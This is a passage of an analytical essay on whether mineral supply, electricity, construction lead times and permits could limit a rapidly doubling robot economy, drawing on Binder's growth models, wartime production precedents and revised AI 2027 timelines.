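Oil is the only material for which Binder finds an absolute limit within a few doublings of the economy. The world has burned about 1,570 billion barrels and could still recover about 1,500 billion with known methods. He estimates that a third of past use, some 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. He bases this estimate on investment's share of world output, about a quarter, and on the higher energy use of the industries that produce capital goods.

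Doubling the capital stock would then take another 500 billion barrels of oil, plus what trucks, ships and chemical plants used in the meantime, for a total of 700 to 1,000 billion. That is possible, but it would use up the cheap oil, which costs about $27 a barrel to produce in the Middle East, compared with $90 in the Arctic. Increasing the capital stock fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels. Even if companies learned to extract another 1,000 to 1,500 billion from oil shale, there would barely be enough.

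The calculation assumes that builders keep using oil as they did in the past. Much of that oil powered lorries and diggers that could run on electricity, and some was used to build houses and holiday resorts that a robot economy would not build. Oil therefore limits growth mainly if machines keep using today's engines.

Natural gas would last longer. People have burned only about 16 per cent of the technically recoverable supply, so Binder expects it to run short only when the economy is eight to ten times its present size. Coal would outlast the metals. On the wide account, eight doublings of the robot stock would take 256 billion tonnes of steel. Making that steel would use about 185 billion tonnes of coal, less than a fifth of proved reserves, and release some 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as all fossil fuels now release in 13 years. If the stock doubled every year, half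 of that carbon dioxide would enter the air in the last year.

### The effect on growth

Binder included these higher costs in his growth model by raising the capital that mining industries need per dollar of output. The base case is an economy that runs its plants as it would in an emergency and pays for its robots and computing.

| Change to the base case | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
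|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need 10 times the capital | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| All mines and wells need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Oil and gas wells need 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| All mines and wells need 10 times the capital | 0.32 | 2.2 |

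Metal ores have little effect on the growth rate, because metal mines are a small part of the capital that a growing economy must build. Binder estimates that realistic declines in ore grade would lower the rate by only about 0.02. Fuel has a much larger effect, mostly through oil and gas. An economy that maximized only its growth rate would keep burning them even at five times the capital cost, because solar panels with batteries would slow growth more.

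The model probably understates the inputs needed to mine poor ore. It increases the mines' capital but not their yearly purchases, although a mine that crushes three times as much rock also uses about three times as much electricity, diesel and grinding steel. These purchases are a small item, so doubling or tripling them would still leave them fairly small. The model also assumes that mines expand as fast as everything else, which is impossible with present lead times.

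### Aluminium for copper, and old metal for new

Aluminium is the main alternative to copper in wires. It conducts only 61 per cent as well as copper of the same thickness, so an aluminium cable has to be thicker, though it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. According to Binder's figures, motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those wound with copper, but the extra size and weight matter little in a substation.

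*Copper Recycling Flow Model for the United States Economy* is less optimistic about substitutes for copper. It reports that aluminium, steel, plastics and optical fibre all perform relatively poorly in the uses that make up more than 70 per cent of copper demand. Aluminium joints, for example, tend to loosen and corrode. But buyers accept worse materials when the better one becomes expensive enough. A robot economy could also save copper for the uses where it helps most. A robot's body contains 5 kilograms, about a three-hundredth of the copper needed to support the robot.

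Comparing the energy needed to make each metal gives a rough idea of when switching from copper to aluminium would be worthwhile. Half a kilogram of new aluminium takes about 100 megajoules to make and replaces a kilogram of copper, which takes about 60. If mining and milling account for three-quarters of copper's energy and rise in inverse proportion to ore grade, the two metals need equal energy when the grade falls to about 0.26 per cent copper. Binder expects that grade when the economy is about five times larger, well before miners reach Skinner's barrier. Smelting the 0.75 tonnes of aluminium that would replace all the copper used for one robot and its industry takes 11 megawatt-hours. Spread over a year, that adds 1.3 kilowatts for each new robot to the 20 kilowatts that the robot and its industry already use. A shortage of copper ore is therefore unlikely to stop a robot economy from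 growing if it has enough electricity and smelters.

Recycling would help much less. The International Copper Association's *New Dynamic Model Provides Global Copper Stock-and-Flow Landscape* (2017) estimates that products containing over 26 Mt of copper entered service in 2015, while discarded products contained about 12 Mt. Recovering all 12 Mt would provide enough copper for 8 million robots a year on the wide account. Old scrap supplies about 7 per cent of American copper consumption, according to Flanagan, and about 28 per cent of aluminium consumption, according to Merrill.

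A government could also strip copper from things people still use. All the copper in use in 2015, about 441 Mt, would equip roughly 290 million robots, nearly enough for five doublings, but recovering it would mean tearing out the world's power grids and household wiring.

### Can growth be explosive on a finite planet?

Economists and geologists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether minerals will run out. *Mass-Balance-Consistent Geological Stock Accounting* summarizes both sides. Optimists point out that inflation-adjusted mineral prices have stayed roughly stable over a century, even though extraction accelerated. Pessimists reply that ore grades have fallen and that damage and conflict around mines have grown. So far the optimists have the better record, since the shortages that the Club of Rome predicted in *The Limits to Growth* did not occur. For copper, Arndt and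 Philibert (2025) conclude that reserves and resources can support expected demand with only a small fall in grade.

That conclusion assumes that demand grows about as fast as it has in recent decades. If copper mining instead doubled every year from today's 23 Mt, reserves that would last 43 years at present output would be gone in five. The full 5 billion tonnes of resources, about five times as much, would last just over seven years, and discovering as much again would add one more. Exponential growth on Earth therefore has to end, and if output doubled every year, it would end soon.

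These limits don't stop the early doublings. Seven years of annual doubling would multiply output 128-fold, enough to transform any economy, and most of the metal would be used in the last two or three years. Geological limits allow a hundredfold growth in robots, but not a millionfold growth with today's materials.

Past growth in ore reserves is weaker evidence for optimism about supply than optimists usually suppose. Copper reserves have grown 3.5-fold since 1970, doubling about every 30 years. Companies had no reason to look for more, so reserves could probably have grown faster. But to keep up with a robot stock that doubled every year, reserves would have to grow about thirty times faster than they did, and nobody has tried to expand them at that rate.

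### Land and heat

If recycling and substitution kept metal from running out, energy would limit the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each. At 20 kilowatts per robot, the figure in the wide account, the same energy would run 500 billion. Collecting that much energy with today's panels would take solar farms covering twice the Earth's surface, because such farms yield about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over the year.

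At that yield, each robot and its industry need 2,000 square metres of solar farm. After ten doublings from 10 million robots, the farms would cover about 20 million square kilometres, more than the area of Russia. During the thirteenth doubling, they would need more than all the land on Earth. By the end of that doubling, the robots and their industry would use 1,600 terawatts of electricity. Nearly all of it would turn into heat, a little over 3 watts for every square metre of the planet. If the electricity came from reactors, this heat would cause about as much warming as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Solar panels would add less, since the ground beneath them would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

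## How much faster could automated industry build power plants and mines?

Current lead times are long partly because crews mostly work by day, manufacturers expand only when they trust that orders will last, and permits take years. Robots that work around the clock and AI systems that do the engineering would remove part of this delay. The rest comes from steps that extra labour can't speed up, such as mapping a new ore body.

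### Wartime precedents

The nearest historical equivalent is wartime, when governments will pay almost any price for more output. Denain and Rivière collected six wartime cases and compared how fast output grew before and after demand jumped. The last column of the table converts their figures into doubling times.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
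| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |

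They conclude that in the most comparable cases the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, and that growth can stay this fast for years if demand lasts. For mature products such as robot arms and drones, output would then double every 10 to 16 months. The scenarios assume about the same pace, and people did nearly all the work in the historical cases.

However, planes and tanks are finished goods, and their makers took over car plants and bought steel from existing mills. Industries further up the supply chain grew more slowly. American aluminium output rose from roughly 150,000 tonnes in 1939 to over 800,000 in 1943, doubling a little more than every year and a half, and the new smelters relied heavily on new dams for power. Steelmaking capacity, already the largest in the world, grew by only about a sixth during the war. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing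 and took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency. Power supply and mining are more like steelmaking than tank production, because they are already huge and every other industry depends on them.

### Robot factories and their gearboxes

Robot factories would not take long to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think that, if funding were unlimited, building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, where converting a car plant would be quicker, at six to ten months. They estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Labour is therefore a small obstacle even before robots can help.

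Parts are a larger constraint. A simple humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal gearboxes, a sturdy type often used in the elbows. The world makes about 3 million high-precision planetary gearboxes and 2 million cycloidal ones a year, each enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other machines use them. Supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be enough for 1.25 million robots a year, and servo motors for about 4.5 million.

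Investment should ease the shortage of precision gearboxes. Making them requires micrometre tolerances but no clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding and accepting low margins. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand exploded. Their wartime comparison alone would put humanoid output at 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for limits on factories and gearboxes, they consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

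These estimates leave out robots building robots. Denain and Rivière expect that to matter only after the first few waves of production, when enough capable machines are at work to speed up construction and component supply. Robots could then copy a gearbox factory almost entirely, since it consists of machine tools in a large building, but copying a copper mine also requires a second ore body.

### What waiting costs

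A half-built factory ties up steel and machines that could have been producing something. Binder calculates how much such construction lags slow an automated economy. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average lag is about half the building time. If a factory takes six months to build, the first beams sit idle for six months and the last machines for almost no time.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a two-year lag adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a project. In an economy that grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same capital could have grown almost fivefold in those two years. A simple equation describes the effect. Suppose capital could reproduce itself at a rate a if every new machine worked at once, but each one starts only after L years. The growth rate g then satisfies

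g = a × e^(−gL)

If a is 0.79, Binder's rate for factories running as they would in an emergency, and the lag is half a year, g falls to 0.59 and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 14. His full model, which has hundreds of industries, gives almost the same answer. The table shows its doubling times in months for different average lags.

| Equipment lag | No lag for structures | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
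|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| About 5 weeks | 11 | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| 6 months | 13 | 14 | 15 | 18 |

Even if structures take about four years to build, which means an average lag of two years, the economy doubles every year and a half. Lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. In the simple equation with a one-year lag, doubling *a* raises growth only from 0.49 to 0.75.

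In Part 3 of the series, Binder gives every industry its own lag. His fast case removes all regulatory and administrative delays and assumes that robot crews match the fastest demonstrated building times. Growth is then about 0.68 a year. For a large transformer, he counts only the three months it takes to make, because he treats the years that buyers now wait as a queue. This is reasonable once growth is steady and transformer factories are large enough. At first the factories would be too small, so a robot economy would have to join the queue or enlarge them.

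Suppose a mine starts producing, on average, three years after the money for it is spent. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, this delay has about the same effect as making the mine six times as expensive. Metal mines are such a small part of the economy that even this would hardly slow the economy's growth. Binder made a similar argument on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as djbinder. Replying to a question about chip factories, he argued that a sector can compensate for long lead times by producing more.

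That answer works only if construction started early enough. If demand doubles every year, a mine that takes four years to build must be sized for 16 times the demand on the day work begins. An economy that had grown steadily for a decade would already have such mines under construction. At the start of a boom, an economy would have only the projects that companies had begun to meet earlier demand, and it would have to rely on those until the first new mines opened, however much it spent.

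### Changing what the economy makes

Today's economy also makes too little machinery and metal for rapid growth. Binder modelled how long it would take to change this once robots and AI can do all the work.

A simple version has investors put a share s of each year's national output into a separate automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If that sector grows at rate g and needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it matches the rest of the economy after

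T = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

With g at 0.6, k at 3 and s at 13 per cent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, T is 4.5 years. If investors diverted only 0.1 per cent, T would be 12.5 years. Cutting investment more than a hundredfold delays the doubling by only eight years. A few determined investors or one small country could therefore start the process even if almost everyone else stayed out.

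The fuller model has 71 industries and an imaginary planner who decides at each moment what to build, while people go on consuming as much as they do now. If the aim is growth over a long enough period, the best plan is to build up machinery and metals first, then use them to make everything else. This plan is nearly the same whatever the planner wants in the end. Machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and the other utilities grow the slowest of the key industries.

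Electricity supply grows slowly partly because the industry is already large. Machinery makes up only about 1 per cent of today's output, so a modest amount of redirected labour and steel can double it, but doubling electricity supply means building a second set of power stations and lines as large as the first. Power stations and lines also need a lot of equipment per dollar of sales, so machinery and construction have to grow first. The planner can't delay expanding the power supply because every other growing industry uses electricity.

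The next table shows how many years utilities take to reach two and then four times their present output. It assumes that plants run as they would in an emergency and that robots and computing cost what Binder expects. The saving rate is the highest share of output that people are willing to invest.

| Saving rate | No lag: 2×, 4× | Half-year lag: 2×, 4× | One-year lag: 2×, 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
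| No limit | 2.4, 3.8 | 4.1, 6.0 | 5.6, 7.8 |
| 50 per cent | 2.6, 4.5 | 4.3, 6.6 | 5.8, 8.4 |
| 30 per cent | 3.8, 6.6 | 5.3, 8.5 | 6.7, over 10 |

In the realistic cases, the first doubling takes four to five years and the next takes about two more. Saving more than about 70 per cent doesn't help, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings for their parts saves a few months at most, because most of them are homes, shops and offices, which are either in use or of little value to a factory.

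An electricity supply that doubles in 4.3 years grows by about 17 per cent a year. China managed 12 per cent in the 2000s, and the few countries that reached 20 per cent started from tiny systems. The first doubling is therefore only a little faster than anything people have done at this scale, so it is believable for an industry with unlimited labour. A second doubling in 2.3 years would mean growth of 35 per cent a year, and no national power system has grown that fast.

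If the rest of the world followed the same path as the United States in the model, doubling world electricity generation would add 3.6 terawatts, enough for about 180 million robots at the wide account's 20 kilowatts each. A stock of 10 million robots that doubled every year would reach 180 million in a little over four years. The model and the scenarios therefore roughly agree, provided that the years are counted from when machines can do every job and that the whole world takes part. In the model, the number of robots in the United States passes 20 million around the fourth year.

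The planner never makes mistakes, though, and every investor follows the plan. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, since Binder calculates the fastest feasible path. He mentions that investors may hesitate at first and that robot crews would need time to learn. He also thinks industry will already have shifted towards automation by the time AI can do all the work, which would shorten the transition.

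### Energy payback as a speed limit

The power supply can still limit growth after the transition. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If all of its output goes into building more sources like it, the shortest possible doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time. Solar farms with a payback time of one year could therefore grow at a rate of at most 1 per year, doubling in about eight months.

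Making the steel, aluminium and copper in today's solar farms takes roughly 20,000 gigajoules per megawatt of average output. A megawatt supplies about 31,500 gigajoules of electricity a year, so a farm needs more than seven months to generate as much energy as its metal took to make. Including silicon, glass and installation, the total is typically about a year.

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a longer payback time for a solar power industry, 19 months, because it includes what every supplier uses. With that payback time, the industry takes at least 13 months to double. The whole economy grows at 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months. The share of electricity that goes into expanding and renewing the power supply is the growth rate multiplied by the payback time, here 75 per cent, which leaves a quarter for making everything else. With today's mostly fossil-fuelled power stations,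 the same share is below 10 per cent.

Removing the energy constraint altogether would only cut the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. With current power stations and no offices or other human facilities to build, the growth rate is 1.15 a year. Without the energy constraint it would be about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

Binder's solar cases assume four hours of battery storage. A commenter under Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply. Solar plants that run all night need about 15 hours of storage. At today's battery prices, the extra storage would make the growth rate in those cases lower than he calculated.

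### Solar panels that last a year

Glass and frames make up most of the weight of today's solar panels and protect them for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel has done most of its useful work within a year, because by then newer panels far outnumber it. Binder therefore designed his solar power system to last only one year.

The panel is a plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well, one for visible light and one for infrared. The whole sheet weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. Converters raise the voltage, and aluminium lines carry the power up to 1,000 kilometres. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust.

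If materials take as much energy to produce as they do today, building this system takes 0.90 megajoules per watt of average delivered power. A watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system returns the energy used to build it in just over ten days. The panel accounts for a sixth of that energy. The lines and converters account for almost two-thirds, mostly because of the long distance, and storage accounts for the rest.

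The smelters and workshops that make the parts take energy to build too, and in a fast-growing economy they are always new, so little of that cost has been spread over past output. For each step Binder estimates how long a plant must run before the energy in its products equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell designed to last a year takes about 2.6 terajoules to build and makes metal worth 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even after 16 days. Adding up all the steps gives an equation for the daily growth rate g:

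10.4g + 154g² = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. The time needed to make parts and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. With up to 12 days of transport and delay at every link in the supply chain, it is still about a month or less. These are limits on the power supply, so the whole economy would grow more slowly.

Much of the design is untested. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28 per cent efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them at large scale, and the film would have to survive a year of weather on bare ground. The battery catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. With a simpler catalyst, the battery would return 50 per cent of the energy put into it instead of 55. Binder used AI models to size the components and the factories. Most of his plants are between one and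 six times lighter than today's equivalents, but the trucks for the last leg need about a nineteenth of the energy to build, relative to the energy their freight carries.

At 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use, the system would also need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Iodine can come from seawater at a higher price, and Binder expects engineers could find a cell without caesium.

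He also allows for decades of engineering progress in his design. AI might make that progress faster, but the first doublings would have to use the panels, turbines and reactors that factories can make now. His calculation leaves out complex machines such as robots, vehicles and chips, and he says their long supply chains could well be a tighter limit than energy.

Part 3's estimates for ordinary equipment have similar weaknesses. Removing offices and the like raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, and Binder's other changes to production methods raise it to about 1.3, a doubling time of six and a half months. But the estimates of how much material designers could save on each type of equipment came from the AI model Claude, and no experiments support them. Structures provide about half of that saving, and Binder notes that a foundation's size depends on its load, regardless of how long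 the building has to last.

### The slowest input

Economists have a general reason to doubt that growth would be so fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe production as a chain of tasks in which weak links limit total output. A factory that makes one part a thousand times faster still has to wait for the others. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower, even with continued improvement in the machines for tasks already automated. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers will change.

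Binder replies that a few tasks only people can do would slow growth less than this suggests, because workers displaced by machines could move to those tasks. If one task in 20 still needed people, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is more than four doublings, enough for the early part of any scenario. This assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining work and get to where it is done.

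The objection has less force against a calculation like Binder's than against most growth forecasts, because his equations already assume that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so one slow industry holds back all the others. But the equations only cover what industries buy. Permits, five-year geological surveys and the consent of villages near mines hardly appear in purchase records, so the model can't treat them as scarce.

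Chips could be another bottleneck that the tables miss. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that mine the materials for chip factories, build the factories and then run them, so that more chips lead to better AI and better robots. It also argues that time lags make a very sudden take-off unlikely. djbinder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, since they need only a small share of all capital, but says he has not examined this in detail.

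### Higher prices, better management

When demand for a material exceeds supply, its price rises. Binder expects this at the start of the boom, when investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. Idle plants would reopen, and human employment in factories might rise for a while. A robot economy could afford the higher prices. At $12,000 a tonne, the 1.5 tonnes of copper needed for each robot cost $18,000. Even at ten times that price, the copper would cost less than the $260,000 of labour that Binder estimates one robot replaces in a year.

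High prices thus move metal from car makers and households to robot factories. They do little to increase mine output in the first two or three years, because a mine that already runs day and night can't produce much more.

Davidson and Hadshar describe a different route to early growth, in which they expect that AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, before robots replace anyone. By their rough estimate, workers would become twice as productive, organisations would become three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work. They cite the large differences in pay between and within countries as a sign that most people could work much better.

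This is plausible for construction, workshops and assembly, where much of the equipment stands idle for most of the week. It is less plausible for steelworks and aluminium smelters, which could raise their output by about a fifth at most. Better managers could plan new smelters faster, but they can't get ten times as much metal from existing ones.

### Permits and ore bodies

Governments could slow everything described so far, as Texas did with its data centres. Binder argues that they could not stop it for long, because if one state banned automated factories, investors would build them in another, and countries that allowed them would soon be far richer than those that didn't. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder for Forethought, summarises his result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. That fits the lag table, where a two-year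 lag for structures still gives a doubling time of 17 months, but it would not fit the decades that some mines have waited for approval.

In another podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes would have a structural advantage in such a race. These regimes probably would have an advantage in permitting, since a government that can override objectors can build power lines and mines sooner. A listener commented that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tooling and supply chains, which governments can't speed up by decree.

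Competition between countries works better for factories than for mines, because a company can build a robot factory or solar farm in another country but can't move an ore body. Still, countries that welcome miners have enough undeveloped ore for Binder's argument to hold in part. Indonesia's nickel boom showed how quickly capital moves to a country with a willing government, and what local residents may have to put up with.

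Exploration is harder to speed up. Robots could drill more holes at once and keep drilling through the night, and AI could analyze the rock cores within hours. But geologists use the results from each round of drilling to decide where to drill next, so the rounds would still have to happen one after another, even if more rigs made each one shorter.

### Processes that take a fixed time

Chemistry limits how fast some industrial steps can go. In Part 3, Binder lists several that even a fully automated industry could not skip, including the curing of concrete and furnace linings and the slow start-up of chemical plants. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to pass through the factory. Copper takes about a week to refine with electricity, because a stronger current would spoil the metal.

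Fixed processing times matter more the faster output doubles. If output doubles every year, a 90-day process has to start about 19 per cent more units each day than it finishes. If output doubles every month, as in the later part of romeo's scenario, the process has to start eight times as many as it finishes. Processing times are therefore a minor problem at the speeds in *AI 2027* but a serious obstacle to growth ten times faster.

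The table shows which delays robots and AI could plausibly shorten. The times with automation are guesses based on the roughly threefold speed-up that Binder assumes for starting up new plants and on the fastest projects to date.

| Step | Time now | With robots and AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a solar farm | About a year | 2–4 months | Delivery of panels and transformers |
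| Making a large transformer | 3 months, after a wait of years | 1–2 months, once factories have grown | Drying the insulation, testing |
| Doubling a turbine maker's capacity | 2–3 years | About a year | Casting and testing blades |
| Finding and studying a copper deposit | About 12 years | 1–3 years | Successive rounds of drilling |
| Building a copper mine | 2–3 years | About a year | Shafts, waste dams, starting up the mill |
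| Permits | Months to decades | The same, unless governments act | Politics, courts and local consent |

Human crews opened Pilbara Minerals' lithium mine within four years of the first drilling. An automated miner might open a new copper mine in two to four years, and expand an existing one in one or two, if the host country were willing. That would be several times faster than today, but a robot stock that doubled annually would grow 4- to 16-fold in the two to four years before a new mine opened. Until then, new robots would have to be built with metal from existing mines, from scrap and from other customers' orders.

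## Do the late-2020s dates hold?

At today's lead times, a buyer has to order a gas turbine in 2025 or 2026 to have it running in 2030. The scenarios' dates therefore depend partly on what robot makers, miners and power companies are already doing, and partly on how soon AI can speed up their work.

### Robot output in late 2026

Humanoid makers are on course for a little over 50,000 robots in 2026, based on Counterpoint Research's count for the first half of the year. In March, Bank of America forecast 90,000 for 2026 and 1.2 million for 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The bank expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 by 2030. Even so, the factories in *AI 2027* would make the bank's 2030 total in about five weeks.

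Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid output has been doubling every six months. If output kept doubling at that rate from 16,000 robots in 2025, it would reach a million a month in spring 2030, over a year later than in the scenario. They warn that this trend starts from a tiny, anomalous base. Output of established machines grows far more slowly. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and annual output doubles only every eight years.

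Robot makers' targets are also well below the scenario's numbers. Boston Dynamics, which is majority-owned by Hyundai, aims to make 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year by 2028. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla would replace two car lines in Fremont, California, with an Optimus line, with a long-term goal of a million robots a year. *AI 2027* describes this kind of conversion, but the scenario would require 12 such lines at full output by the end of 2028.

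Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that several companies, including Tesla, will have built "large fleets of robots" by 2027, and that this experience will help AI systems design better ones. With about 70,000 humanoids built worldwide in 2025 and 2026 combined, that assumption looks a year or two early.

### How far the authors have moved their dates

The team never held the scenario's dates firmly. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, that median had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Others on the team had later medians and expected slower automation. Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

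The team at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, revised its dates several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In July the project published *AI 2040*, a plan in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would arrive in 2030, two years later than in *AI 2027*. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier.

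The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

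Their main evidence is an 11-week study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the details. METR estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guesses that AI itself causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It rules out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

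Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI-driven progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Only three months earlier, their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November, so its new dates deserve some caution too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He adds that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly shift the dates of later events.

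All these milestones concern research and office work. A five-month lead in that work means the robots arrive five months earlier only if factories and mines respond as quickly as in the original story.

### A calendar to 2032

The next table shows the robot stock in millions at the end of each year. It assumes 10 million robots when output reaches a million a month, and a doubling time of one year after that. The other columns shift the published schedule by five months and by two years to match the revisions.

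| End of year | *AI 2027* as published | Five months earlier (November 2026 revision) | Two years later (*AI 2040* without intervention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10 | 13 | – |
| 2029 | 20 | 27 | – |
| 2030 | 40 | 53 | 10 |
| 2031 | 80 | 107 | 20 |
| 2032 | 160 | 214 | 40 |

The starting point is slightly optimistic. If output rose evenly from almost nothing to a million a month during 2028, factories would have built about 6 million robots by the end of the year and 10 million by the following spring.

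Today's lead times determine when buyers would have had to place orders for equipment that starts work in the middle of each year.

| Starts work in | Gas turbine ordered | Large transformer ordered | Copper mine expansion approved | New high-voltage line begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2025–26 | 2022 |
| 2030 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2026–27 | 2023 |
| 2031 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2027–28 | 2024 |
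| 2032 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2028–29 | 2025 |

At the end of 2026 it is already too late to order almost anything through normal channels for delivery in 2029. Power companies and miners will receive that year what they ordered to serve their present customers. Faster AI progress makes the shortfall worse at first, because it brings the robots' demand forward without speeding up the mines and turbines already on order.

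The two-year delay helps more. Buyers could order most of the equipment for 2031 in time, but only by ordering in 2027 or 2028, before robots existed in large numbers. Few investors would take that risk. GE Vernova also expects its gas turbines to be effectively sold out through 2032 by the end of next year.

### Growth on diverted supply

In the first case, robots work in existing plants, in place of people or on extra shifts. Only the robots, their computers and the robot factories are new, so the middle account applies. The table gives the share of 2025 world output that the new robots would take on the published schedule. The magnet metals are neodymium and praseodymium. The power column compares the robots' new demand with the IEA's forecast growth in electricity consumption, which averages 123 gigawatts a year to 2030. The table extends that forecast to 2032.

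| Year | New robots (millions) | Steel | Aluminium | Copper | Magnet metals | New power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 12% | 11% |
| 2030 | 20 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 25% | 23% |
| 2031 | 40 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 50% | 46% |
| 2032 | 80 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 100% | 91% |

With the two-year delay, 2031 and 2032 would look like the first two rows. Demand for steel and aluminium would be barely noticeable in any of these years. The 1.6 million tonnes of copper needed in 2032 is about as much as accidents and other disruptions took off the market in 2025. This demand would raise prices, particularly if the shortage forecasters expect from 2028 had already begun.

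Car buyers would lose a little more, because building 80 million robots in 2032 would take up about a tenth of the world's car plants. This estimate uses Todd's figures of 80 kilograms per robot and about 135 million tonnes for the world's yearly car output. He assumes that converted plants would produce half their former tonnage in robots. Gearboxes would be a tighter limit than floor space.

A humanoid contains as much magnet material as two or three electric cars, so robots built in 2031 would use half of today's supply of magnet metals. Car makers and wind turbine builders would have to share the rest or switch to designs without rare earths. By 2032 nothing would be left for them unless mines and magnet plants had expanded.

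Electricity affects the most people. At 1.4 kilowatts, a robot and its computing use somewhat more electricity a year than an average American home. In 2031 the new robots would take nearly half of the growth in electricity use that the IEA expects, leaving too little for the air conditioners, electric cars, heat pumps and data centres in its forecast. Robot owners could outbid most of these customers. Governments would then have to decide whether to let them, as Texas has started to do for data centres.

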